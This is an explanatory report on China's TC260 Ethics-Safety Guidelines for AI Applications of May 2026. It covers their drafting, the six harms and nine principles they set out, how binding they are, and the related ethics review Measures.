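# China's Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications (TC260, May 2026)

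## What China published in May 2026, and who wrote it

The Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 are non-binding recommendations for people and organisations in China that build, offer or use AI applications. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts Chinese cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published them on 19 May 2026. The committee's central demand is human leadership, which means that people should keep the power to judge, supervise, intervene in and correct what an AI application does. The guidelines also set out six kinds of harm and nine principles, and give separate advice to developers, service providers and users.

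The guidelines were released in Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, at a sub-forum of the annual China Internet Civilization Conference. Jiang and Shi (2026) reported the release that evening in *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, for the state newspaper China Daily. The document is numbered TC260-005 and describes itself as a "principle-based and reference technical document". This means it consists more of aims than procedures, and firms may consult it without having to prove that they comply. Singapore published two AI documents on 20 and 21 May, and press reports discussed them alongside China's.

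The English title is awkward because the Chinese one is hard to translate. It joins the word for ethics to 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. Mok (2026), in *National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity*, has "Ethics-Safety", as does China Daily, while LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) uses "Ethical Security" for the draft of the same document. The double meaning also helps to explain why a cybersecurity committee writes about ethics at all. In the AI risk framework that TC260 released in September 2024, ethics was one of four areas in which an AI application can do damage, as SESEC explained in a summary of the committee's plans for AI standards. The other three were networks, the physical world and human cognition. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a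 project that the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and Europe's standards bodies pay for.)

### Developers, service providers, users and agents

TC260 published a short official interpretation with the guidelines, defining their three audiences. In SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), developers do "app development, technological innovation, algorithm iteration", and service providers supply services to "specific entities". Users are people who use the resulting system, product or service at work or in daily life. These are roles, so one organisation can hold several. If a hospital buys a symptom-checking chatbot from a software firm and offers it to patients, the firm is the developer, the hospital is the service provider and the patients are users. If the hospital then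 retrains the chatbot on its own records, it arguably becomes a developer too.

TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a January draft of a general guide to the safety of AI applications, lists four roles: data suppliers, those who build and deploy a system, operators, and users. But the May guidelines have no separate heading for data suppliers.

The same January draft defines an AI agent as an intelligent system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act by itself to reach a particular goal, generally with memory, planning and the use of tools. TC260 took this definition from one of its earlier frameworks. A program that compares fares, picks one and pays for it, possibly before anyone has reviewed the choice, meets the definition, but a chatbot that only recommends a flight does not.

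### The committee and its documents

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards, but SESEC (2024) describes it as led jointly by the Standardization Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The agenda of the committee's spring meetings, which SESEC (2026) attended, lists Wang Jingtao as both chairman of TC260 and a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) acts as the secretariat, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. CESI is a think tank subordinate to the industry ministry, according to the translators' preface to its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021).

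The guidelines lack the force of a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration, but one of the agency's deputy directors chairs the committee they come from. A compliance officer in a Chinese company would have good reason to read them as a sign of what the regulator thinks.

The weight of a TC260 text depends on what kind of document it is. The Standardization Administration issues national standards as either mandatory or recommended, while TC260 and its secretariat publish other papers under the committee's name.

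| Kind of document | Prefix | Issuer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory national standard | GB | Standardization Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | Standardization Administration | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services |
| Technical document | TC260 and a serial number | TC260 | TC260-003, the 2024 forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025 |
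| Practice guide | TC260-PG | TC260's secretariat | TC260-PG-20211A, on preventing AI ethics risks |

Recommended standards are legally voluntary, but regulators often use them as a benchmark for compliance with binding statutes, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. They also make up most of TC260's output on AI. In early 2025, SESEC counted twelve published recommended standards on AI security, three practice guides and one technical document. TC260 was then preparing one mandatory standard, probably the one on labelling.

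TC260-005 is labelled a "technical document" and its number lacks the letters PG, which puts it in the same series as TC260-003, although SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* calls it a "practice guideline". The distinction matters because technical documents often serve as groundwork for a national standard, or as "quasi-standards" until one exists, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter's *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). TC260 published TC260-003, its safety requirements for generative AI services, in early 2024 and had a draft recommended standard on the same subject out for comment by May of that year. The finished standard carries a 2025 number. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also treats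 the technical document as a source for the later standard.

The ethics-safety guidelines could follow the same path, but they would need more rewriting first because they are mostly principles, with few rules that an inspector can check by counting. TC260-003 had such rules. One required providers to suspend service to a user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. SESEC expects the guidelines to be updated regularly as AI governance matures, and the "1.0" in the title also suggests this. TC260 has released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader catalogue of risks and countermeasures, every year since 2024. The latest came out on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

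### Thirty-two days from draft to final text

TC260 released the draft on 17 April 2026. Its stated purpose was to deal with the challenges of fast-moving technologies such as generative AI and autonomous agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards-setting body issues draft AI ethics guidelines* (2026). The draft already addressed developers, service providers and users. LexisNexis noted that it was also meant as a reference for regulators, industry bodies and outside testers. Comments closed on 26 April, and the final text followed on 19 May, 32 days after the draft.

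The consultation lasted nine days, from a Friday to the Sunday of the following week, which is short even for a non-binding text. TC260 allowed about two months for comments on its draft standard for generative AI services in 2024, and nearly four weeks for comments on a plan for future AI standards in 2025. An outside group that first saw the ethics-safety draft in April had little time to read it, agree on a position and write a reply, while organisations in the drafting group had already given their views.

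*Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) lists Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among those organisations. The last three build AI models and applications, so they helped write advice that applies to them. This is normal for TC260. The January draft general guide lists 22 drafting organisations, including six technology companies (Alibaba's cloud arm, Huawei, Xiaomi, Kuaishou, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business), two state banks and several government institutes.

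Involving these firms makes sense because their engineers know which safeguards work at scale, and a company will find it hard to dismiss a text as impractical if its own staff helped draft it. The drawback is that such a text tends to describe what large firms already do. SESEC more or less confirms this, reporting that the guidelines create no new rules and distil mainstream industry practice into a general reference, mainly to help small and medium-sized enterprises. If that is right, smaller firms have the most to change. Zhou Jingren, an Alibaba partner and senior AI executive, told China Daily that the company had set up an ethics committee for its large language models from the outset.

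Industry objections can also influence TC260. TC260-003 required any provider that built on another company's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities. Chinese AI companies and many experts questioned the rule, and the draft national standard of May 2024 left it out, so providers could build on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3. Geopolitechs interprets the change as a concession by regulators. The same draft also softened the suspension rule by letting each provider set its own threshold.

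None of this shows that Alibaba, Huawei or DeepSeek weakened the ethics-safety guidelines. China Daily lists the institutions but not what each contributed, so any one company's influence is guesswork. The state also had a strong influence on the process, since CESI was both secretariat and drafter, and the chairman came from the internet regulator.

### The reasons given at the launch

China Daily's report on the launch includes two justifications for the guidelines. The first came from Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, which helped draft them. He said AI applications are spreading from generating content to helping with decisions and interactive control, and that agents are making them more autonomous and complex. He said that job displacement, responsibility for decisions and emotional dependence have become more prominent problems as a result, and that they challenge human agency,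 social trust and public order.

His argument is strongest on responsibility. Someone usually reads a letter drafted by an AI system before it goes out and can answer for it, but there may be no such person when the system approves a loan or steers a machine. TC260 described the same shift four months later, in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), as a move from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". The argument fits job displacement less well, because displacement depends on whether firms replace workers, and a person can be fully in control of the system that replaces a colleague.

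Zhang Linghan directs the institute of AI law and governance at China University of Political Science and Law and is an expert with the United Nations' advisory body on AI. She stressed that human leadership must not be weakened, and she credited the guidelines with "detailed pathways" for preventing ethical and safety risks. That description is generous, since the document describes itself as principle-based. She also raised AI's consumption of energy and resources, which Fan had not mentioned.

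### Whether this was China's first such guidance

Barbara Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, went further than the speakers. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, she called the guidelines China's "first comprehensive guidance" on ethics across the entire AI life cycle. She contrasted them with earlier Chinese texts that she considered soft law, limited to certain sectors, or fragmented.

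TC260's own record contradicts this. On 5 January 2021 the committee, which then had a slightly different name, issued a practice guide on preventing ethics-safety risks in AI. According to SESEC's description at the time, the guide addressed organisations and individuals engaged in research and development, design and manufacture, or deployment and application. Its preventive measures extended to use by customers, so it covered the whole life cycle. In January 2026, the draft general guide still referred readers to it for judging an application's effect on ethics-safety.

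A second precedent came in September 2021, when a national committee of AI governance specialists published a set of ethical norms, which CSET translated into English as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Article 1 states the aim of bringing ethics into "the entire AI life cycle". The norms cover management, research, supply and use, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. Article 3 also anticipates human leadership by asking that people be free to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and shut a system down at any time. CSET's translators noted that the norms specified no enforcement or penalties, so they were soft law. The 2026 guidelines are also soft law, so this cannot disqualify the earlier texts as precedents. Li's examples of earlier rules include neither of the 2021 documents.

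Li's other point, that the guidelines extend to agents and humanoid robots, is better supported. The earlier guide dates from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. SESEC's summary of it lists risks to social values, individual rights and fairness, along with blurred responsibility, all of which could apply to a credit-scoring algorithm as much as to any other system. The 2026 text has advice about emotional attachment to AI services and about "cognitive degradation" in people who rely on generated or recommended content. It also encourages developers to share models, tool components and evaluation benchmarks openly, and calls for better security in open-source software. Its concern with energy is new mainly in its detail, since the norms of September 2021 had already mentioned ecologically sustainable development.

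TC260 said more about agents in the framework it released in September 2026, which has a separate appendix on managing their risks. The appendix is nine pages long in the Chinese text.

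## The six harms and nine principles in the guidelines

TC260's official interpretation covers each of the six harms and nine principles in a single line, without examples. This section relies on SESEC's unofficial English translation of those lines, on phrases that Jiang and Shi quoted from the guidelines, and on Li's English version of both lists.

### Six kinds of harm

The first harm listed is "a challenge to human dominance", which means the loss of human leadership. Suppose a city housing office buys an AI system to rank applicants for subsidised flats. At first, officials read the files and change some rankings. Two years later, they approve the whole list each morning, and nobody in the office can tell a rejected family why it was rejected. The officials still have the legal power to decide, but they no longer use it. This is a harm even if every ranking is correct. Jiang and Shi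 report that TC260 wants to avoid "excessive" replacement of human decision-making, so it presumably accepts some replacement.

Disruption of public order could include a fake video of a cracking dam that sends thousands of people in the valley below onto the roads. Li reports that regulators in Shanghai, Zhejiang and several other provinces recently began a four-month enforcement campaign whose targets include AI-made misinformation. But a government can also treat an accurate report of an accident as a threat to order, and TC260's one-line description does not distinguish such a report from a forgery.

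Translators disagree most about the harm to people's thinking. SESEC calls it "overreliance and disconnection", while Li describes it as misinformation and the distortion of knowledge. In its summary of the April draft, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*, the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert calls it "social disengagement". These are different harms, because a student who copies an invented quotation from a chatbot ends up with a false belief, while a widower who talks to a companion app every evening and stops calling his friends may not. The guidelines also warn of "information cocoons", which form when a recommendation system shows people only what they already like.

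Other Chinese authorities share this worry. In April 2026, ten government departments issued the ethics review Measures, trial rules that require ethics review of certain AI research and development. The Measures single out human-machine systems that significantly affect people's behaviour, psychological state or physical health, according to Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026). On 30 November, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. Under these guidelines, developers of robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

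TC260 puts discrimination and polarisation under one heading, although they work differently. SESEC lists unfair algorithmic pricing among the guidelines' topics. For example, a travel app might quote a regular customer more than a newcomer for the same hotel room because its data show that the regular seldom compares prices. This treats individuals unequally, whereas polarisation damages relations between groups. A news feed may promote posts that make two neighbours angry at different groups, because anger holds attention, even though it treats both neighbours, in a sense, equally.

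The harm to life, health and basic rights covers both bodily injury and invasions of privacy. A hospital program could injure a child by misreading the child's weight and recommending an adult dose. On privacy, Guangming Daily's *为AI创新系好“第一粒扣子”* (2026) warned that criminals can now use AI to "steal your face", and cited a police case from Jiaozhou in Shandong province. Many Chinese services let people prove who they are by nodding or blinking at a camera, and victims can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

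Environmental damage, or "systemic ecological stress", is the hardest of the six harms to attribute to any one application. Data centres use electricity and often water for cooling, and a cluster of them could strain a town's reservoir in a dry summer, but a single chatbot's share of that would be tiny. Developers can still avoid wasting energy, for example by using a small model to sort customer emails when it would sort them as well as their largest one.

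These headings describe who or what is harmed. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 instead sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its application, or as secondary effects. If a model invents a drug dose, an engineer using the framework would presumably look for a flaw in the technology, while one using the guidelines would file the case under life and health. The framework is more useful for finding the fault, and the guidelines for deciding how much it matters.

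### What the nine principles would rule out

The official interpretation is also brief about the principles. Article 15 of the ethics review Measures better shows what Chinese authorities mean by several of them, because it lists the questions reviewers should ask about a project. The blog b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces the Measures in a clumsy machine translation that is clear enough on this point.

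The first principle is "promoting human well-being", which the guidelines gloss as "intelligence for good". Under Article 15, reviewers ask whether a project has scientific or social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. A game companion designed to keep children awake and spending money would fail that test. Respect for the right to life has a stronger gloss, "life above all else". It would rule out a delivery app that sets deadlines couriers can meet only by running red lights, even if customers liked the speed.

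The fairness principle would rule out the travel app's pricing, as well as a hiring system trained on a company's past choices that repeats their prejudices in every branch. Under Article 15, reviewers examine how developers selected the training data, whether the algorithm's design is reasonable and what steps the developers took against bias. The next principle, managing risks appropriately, covers illegal use and abuse, and the word "appropriately" implies that some risk will remain. A firm that sold a voice-cloning tool without checking whose voice a customer had uploaded would breach this principle.

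Openness and transparency means "clear and traceable". A medical chatbot that poses as a human doctor is not clear, and a system is not traceable if its makers cannot reconstruct how it reached a decision. The questions in Article 15 include whether developers have reasonably disclosed a system's purpose, operating logic and potential risks. Similarly, under the ministry's robot guidelines, robots should carry prominent markers and must not conceal that they are machines. The privacy principle would rule out a translation app that uploads its users' contact lists without telling them.

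The principle of controllability and trustworthiness, which TC260 explains as "control remains with humans", combines two properties, and a system can have either without the other. For example, an agent that stops making payments when told to, but sends one payment in ten to the wrong account, is controllable but untrustworthy. Article 15 covers both properties. Reviewers ask whether a model can cope with extreme situations and interference, and whether users can guide it and intervene in its basic operation.

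The last two principles are mostly about how a society manages AI, and a single developer would struggle to violate them. "Agile co-governance" means the authorities adjust rules as the technology changes and share the work of governing with companies and others. At most, a firm could violate it by discovering a dangerous flaw common to many products and telling nobody. The guidelines explain "inclusive sharing" as "rejecting monopolies". This principle fits with TC260's encouragement of open models and tools, and a dominant company could violate it by denying smaller rivals access to both.

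None of the nine principles deals with the environment, although environmental damage is one of the six harms, so a firm that used the principles as a checklist could easily miss it. TC260's motto for the whole document does include "promoting sustainable development", and Article 15 treats sustainability as part of human well-being.

### Principles in conflict

Transparency and privacy conflict most often. A patient might ask why a diagnostic system flagged her for further tests. The most informative answer might be the records of the five earlier patients who resembled her most, but those records are private. Article 15 asks for records of data, algorithms and models detailed enough to trace a fault through the whole supply chain, and also for effective protection of private data. A more detailed log makes a fault easier to find, but it also reveals more to a thief or a curious employee.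 A hospital can protect privacy by giving the patient general reasons instead of other people's files, restricting access to its logs and deleting them after a fixed period, though each of these steps reduces transparency.

Protecting privacy also makes unfairness harder to detect. To find out whether its hiring system rejects disabled applicants more often than others, a company has to know which applicants are disabled. TC260 asks service providers to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation), and a company could cite that advice as a reason never to check.

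The encouragement of open models is hard to reconcile with controlling risks. In the April draft, TC260 asked developers to set up a way to recall applications after an incident, as Digital Policy Alert noted. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The right to life can conflict with human control. An automatic brake that reacts faster than a driver saves lives, so letting the driver override it will sometimes lead to a death. The phrase "life above all else" suggests that TC260 would favour the brake, but the interpretation gives no comparable guidance on the other conflicts. The principle of managing risks appropriately comes closest, since it implies weighing one thing against another, but it lets the firm decide how much weight to give each.

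### Between the draft and the final text

The April draft had five harms and six principles, according to Digital Policy Alert. TC260 later added a sixth harm, damage to the environment. The draft's section on principles already dealt with AI's relations with humans, society and nature, as LexisNexis reported. But the draft had no category for environmental harm.

The principles changed more between the draft and the final text. The final text has separate principles for the right to life and for privacy, while the draft asked developers to make privacy a default setting but didn't list it as a principle. TC260 also seems to have split "safety and controllability" into two principles, one on managing risks and one on keeping control.

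The most likely reason for the change is the ethics review Measures, which the government released on 2 April, about two weeks before the draft. The seven principles in Article 3 of the Measures correspond, in order, to the first seven in the guidelines. The machine translation breaks off after "ensure controllability", but Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) names "controllability and trustworthiness" as a focus of the reviews, which supplies the missing half.

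The phrases come from older Chinese texts. Five of the seven are in Article 3 of the general measures on science and technology ethics review (2023), which apply to every field of research, including work with human subjects and laboratory animals. The phrases on privacy and on control are in the Chinese original of the ethical norms of September 2021. This fits the view of Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), that the 2026 Measures are an "extension, refinement and improvement" of China's existing system of science ethics.

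The two principles that go beyond the Measures also have a precedent. In 2019, the committee behind the 2021 norms issued the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, whose eight principles include agile governance and inclusive sharing.

| Final guidelines, May 2026 | Closest principle in the April draft | Earlier Chinese phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human well-being | People-centred design | 增进人类福祉 (2021, 2023) |
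| Right to life | None | 尊重生命权利 (2023) |
| Fairness and impartiality | Fairness and justice | 坚持公平公正 (2023) |
| Managing risks appropriately | Safety and controllability | 合理控制风险 (2023) |
| Openness and transparency | Transparency | 保持公开透明 (2023) |
| Privacy and security | None | 保护隐私安全 (2021) |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Safety and controllability | 确保可控可信 (2021) |
| Agile co-governance | Collaborative governance | 敏捷治理 (2019) |
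| Inclusive sharing | Inclusive benefit-sharing | 包容共享 (2019) |

English versions of the guidelines and the Measures cannot prove that the two use identical Chinese wording, but they match closely even in small details. The 2021 norms refer to "promoting" (促进) fairness and the 2023 measures to "upholding" (坚持) it, and SESEC's translation of the guidelines also uses "upholding". Jiang and Shi's "reasonably controlling risks" is a literal translation of the 2023 phrase. TC260 seems to have replaced its own six principles with the government's seven, while keeping two of its own, on governance and on sharing. A company preparing a project for ethics review can therefore use nearly the same headings for both documents.

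The 2019 principles included shared responsibility and the 2021 norms included "strengthening accountability", but none of the guidelines' nine principles is about who answers for a mistake. TC260 deals with the subject only indirectly, through traceability. This is odd, because Fan Kefeng raised the problem at the launch. The Ministry of Science and Technology, by contrast, included accountability among its basic principles for robots in November.

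The draft also said that developers should not build AI applications with the main aim of replacing human workers. The official interpretation of the final text doesn't mention this, but it is short and may have omitted much that the final text kept. The "main aim" test would have been easy to evade, because almost any company can say that it automates a task to improve quality and that the redundancies are a side effect.

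### Whether social order ranks above the individual

According to SESEC's summary, the guidelines put national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being. Suppose an AI filter on a messaging app flags an accurate post about a chemical leak that officials have not yet confirmed. Nearby residents have an interest in reading it, and the authorities have an interest in preventing panic. If social order comes first, the app should hold the post back.

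The official interpretation, which SESEC translated, does not support this. Human well-being is the first of the nine principles and the right to life is the second. The only line that openly ranks anything is "life above all else", which would favour telling the neighbours about the leak. National interest is not listed among the harms or the principles. The phrase does appear in the introduction to the translation, but SESEC wrote that, not TC260. SESEC may have had a passage from the body of the guidelines in mind, but its summary doesn't quote one.

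However, the order of the principles is weaker evidence of priority than it seems, because reading the list of harms the same way gives the opposite answer. That list puts disruption of public order second and injury to life, health and rights fifth. Human well-being also differs from individual well-being. The guidelines refer to "the common well-being of humanity", and a government can sincerely pursue the common good while overruling individuals.

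Related Chinese documents tend to put the two interests side by side. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes humanity's common well-being the goal of AI development, with social safety and respect for human rights and interests as preconditions. That formula goes back to the 2019 principles. The think tank CSET explains in the introduction to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* that ethics review committees must confirm both that a technology does not endanger human lives and that it does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". According to Li, the guidelines similarly require service providers to have human oversight where national security, the public interest, or the safety of individuals and their property is at stake.

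The published wording supports a more modest claim than SESEC's. TC260 wants to protect both social order and individuals, and apart from the line about life, it does not say which takes priority. SESEC could still be right about what would happen in practice. Given the committee's ties to the internet regulator, an app company that had to choose between an official's concerns and a resident's would probably put the official's first. But that is a prediction about Chinese institutions, and the company could not cite the nine principles to justify its choice.

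## Whether the guidelines bind anyone, and which laws do

The guidelines create no duty and no penalty of their own, so a regulator could not fine a company for breaching their principles. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists them as non-mandatory guidance and notes that ethics documents of this kind "are not statutory requirements". TC260 takes a similar position in its official interpretation, which ends, in SESEC's translation, with a note that matters such as personal information and intellectual property remain subject to the applicable laws and regulations.

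Other Chinese rules nevertheless make much of what TC260 recommends compulsory. For example, the guidelines cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which a mandatory national standard also covers. A video app that didn't label its AI-made clips would be breaking the law, even though TC260-005 is voluntary.

### Commentary that treats the guidelines as binding

Li writes in her column on the guidelines that developers "must satisfy security assessment requirements" and that service providers "must introduce compulsory human oversight" in high-risk settings such as finance, healthcare and education. Neither duty comes from the guidelines, and only the security assessment has a firm legal basis elsewhere.

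Since November 2018, online services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as forums and chat rooms, have had to undergo a security assessment. According to Morrison Foerster, all of China's AI-specific regulations extend this requirement to AI services with the same capacity. So Li's "must" is correct for a company that runs a popular chatbot, but not for one whose program sorts parcels in a warehouse.

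Compulsory human oversight is harder to find in the law. The closest general provision is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. If a bank's algorithm rejects a woman's loan application, she can therefore insist that a person look at it, but nobody at the bank has to read her file unless she does. Oversight in Li's sense would involve a person whether or not she complained.

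Regulators have also hesitated to require human takeover. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), when they finished the rules on AI companions in April 2026, they replaced a proposed duty of human takeover in emergencies with a softer duty to intervene. Banks and hospitals could still face stricter rules from the regulators that supervise AI in their sectors. A lawyer may have good reason to tell clients that they "must" follow a text the internet regulator evidently favours, but that advice is about prudence rather than legal obligation.

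### The binding rules on the same subjects

China has no single AI law. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), but nobody has published an official draft. China Briefing (2026) instead reports that lawmakers dropped a comprehensive law from the 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules. Companies therefore have to look for their duties in several general statutes and in separate rules for each technology. A 2025 amendment added AI ethics to the Cybersecurity Law as Article 20, but the article directs the state to strengthen ethical governance and sets no detailed obligations for companies.

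| Subject in the guidelines | Binding rule | Main duties | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data and automated decisions | Personal Information Protection Law (November 2021) | Make automated decisions fair and transparent; explain major ones on request; let people refuse fully automated ones | RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Labelling of AI content | Labelling Measures and mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 (September 2025) | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata; platforms check for them | None of their own; other laws apply |
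| Recommendation algorithms and pricing | Algorithm Recommendation Provisions (March 2022) | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; set no unreasonable price differences | RMB 100,000 for some breaches, such as a missing switch; other laws apply to pricing |
| Generative AI services | Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Use lawful training data; prevent discriminatory and illegal output; handle complaints; file certain services with the regulator | None of their own; up to RMB 10 million under the Cybersecurity Law for the gravest failures to stop banned content |

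The dates are when each rule took effect. The fines differ greatly. For a company with turnover above RMB 1 billion, 5% is more than RMB 50 million, so a large platform could be fined hundreds of millions under the personal information law. The RMB 100,000 fine for a missing switch would be insignificant for the same platform, although regulators can also order it to suspend updates.

Several rules can apply to one practice. The travel app that charges regular customers more than newcomers would violate the ban on unreasonable price differences, which the law firm Han Kun describes in its survey of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Because the app sets prices automatically from personal data, it would also breach Article 24 of the personal information law. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles algorithmic discrimination as a competition and consumer protection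 issue. For this practice, the guidelines add little beyond a reminder of these existing rules.

Labelling rules also overlap. Since January 2023, providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter voices, faces and other media, have had to mark synthetic content and verify users' real names. The 2025 Labelling Measures extended the marking duty to AI-generated content in general. They also require providers to restrict the spread of unlabelled material on their own platforms, through user terms or technical means, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Platforms that distribute AI-generated content must check it for hidden labels and notify users, according to Legal 500.

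The guidelines matter more on subjects that binding rules don't cover. The Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research that the public cannot use. They don't apply to a chatbot that a factory builds for its own engineers, although the personal information law applies if the chatbot handles data about staff. None of the four sets of rules in the table limits how much energy a model uses or requires a developer to share it openly, so TC260 can only try to persuade developers on those subjects.

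### How voluntary documents gain force

Chinese statutes often use words such as "reasonable" and "necessary", but inspectors need more concrete criteria for assessing companies. Recommended standards often provide these criteria, and companies commonly use them as a reference because they also indicate where regulators are heading, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in China*.

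Customers can also make a standard binding in practice. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated sectors to require bidders in their tenders to conform to a later TC260 draft before any law does. For a software firm that sells mainly to state banks, that requirement would be about as binding as a law.

The best-known precedent is TC260-003, the safety requirements for generative AI services of 29 February 2024. The Interim Measures had taken effect six months earlier and required many providers to file their services with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch. TC260-003 set out what that assessment should cover, including the training data, the model and the safeguards around it. A company that wanted to launch a chatbot therefore had a strong reason to follow it. By the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, providers had registered more than 700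 generative AI models, and consultants were reportedly charging between RMB 15,000 and RMB 80,000 per filing for preparation and assessment.

GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that followed, is still legally voluntary. Both texts got their force from the filing procedure, which providers could not avoid.

Labelling went further, from guidance to binding law. In August 2023, TC260 adopted a practice guide, the lowest tier of document it issues, on marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both visible and hidden marks. Two years later, both kinds of label became compulsory, with a mandatory national standard to specify them.

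Most guidance never becomes mandatory. Morrison Foerster's list of non-mandatory ethics documents still includes the governance principles of 2019, TC260's practice guide of January 2021 and the ethical norms of September 2021. All three were at least four years old when the guidelines came out. Some of their phrases reappeared in the ethics review Measures, but inspectors can do little to enforce a phrase in a list of principles.

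Unlike the older ethics texts, the two documents that did become binding explained how to carry out duties that already existed in binding rules, and they contained points an outsider could check, such as whether a picture carries a label. On that basis, the ethics-safety guidelines as a whole will probably remain non-binding. Parts of them could still become binding, particularly the advice on opting out and on emergency intervention, which a regulator could turn into a checklist fairly easily.

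This is most likely to happen in ethics review. AI Safety in China reports that CESI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, have announced supporting standards for ethics review. These will cover risk assessment, ethics committees, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. CESI also helped draft the guidelines, so it is unlikely to ignore them.

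### Ethics review, step by step

The ethics review Measures are the binding rules closest in subject to the guidelines. The official Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026, and the Measures took effect that day, although the government did not publish them until early April. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists the ten departments that issued them, including the ministries responsible for industry and science, the internet regulator, the central bank and the National Health Commission. The Measures apply to AI research and technical development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They mainly cover how people develop a system, whereas the guidelines also cover how people offer and use it.

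Whether a company that develops AI needs its own ethics committee depends on how one reads Article 9. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) takes the article to cover every university, research institute and company that develops AI. This reading has some support, since the drafters deleted the qualification "where conditions permit". But Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 general rules on science ethics, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Article 4 requires AI organisations to form a committee only if their research involves sensitive areas of ethics. A company developing software that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin pump without asking anyone first would need a committee on either reading. A small firm that writes software to sort invoices would probably need one only on the first.

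A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in AI, ethics and law, people of different genders and people from other organisations. At least five members must attend a meeting, and SESEC mistakenly gives this number as the usual minimum membership. The company must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. A company without a capable committee can commission an outside service centre to review its projects.

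#### What the company files

The project head applies to the committee with three sets of papers. The first is a work plan covering the project's purpose, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. The second assesses the ethical risks and explains how the team will monitor them, prevent harm and respond to an emergency. The third is a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. For the insulin software, the risk assessment would presumably have to explain what happens if a sensor fails overnight.

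The committee then chooses a procedure. Two members can use a simplified one if the project's risks are no greater than those of everyday life, or if the team is making only a small change to approved work. If either member objects or the two disagree, the project goes to a full meeting.

#### The six matters under review

Article 15 groups its questions under six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and privacy. Under responsibility, which has no counterpart among the nine principles, reviewers check the developers' logs and whether staff are properly qualified. If the insulin pump gave a patient too much, the logs should show which reading led to the dose, but they would not determine whether the company, the hospital or the doctor should pay for the harm.

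#### The decision and expert re-examination

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases. Under the 2023 rules, which fill the gaps in the Measures, at least two-thirds of the members present must agree. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same body that made the decision.

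Three kinds of work also need a re-examination by outside experts:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

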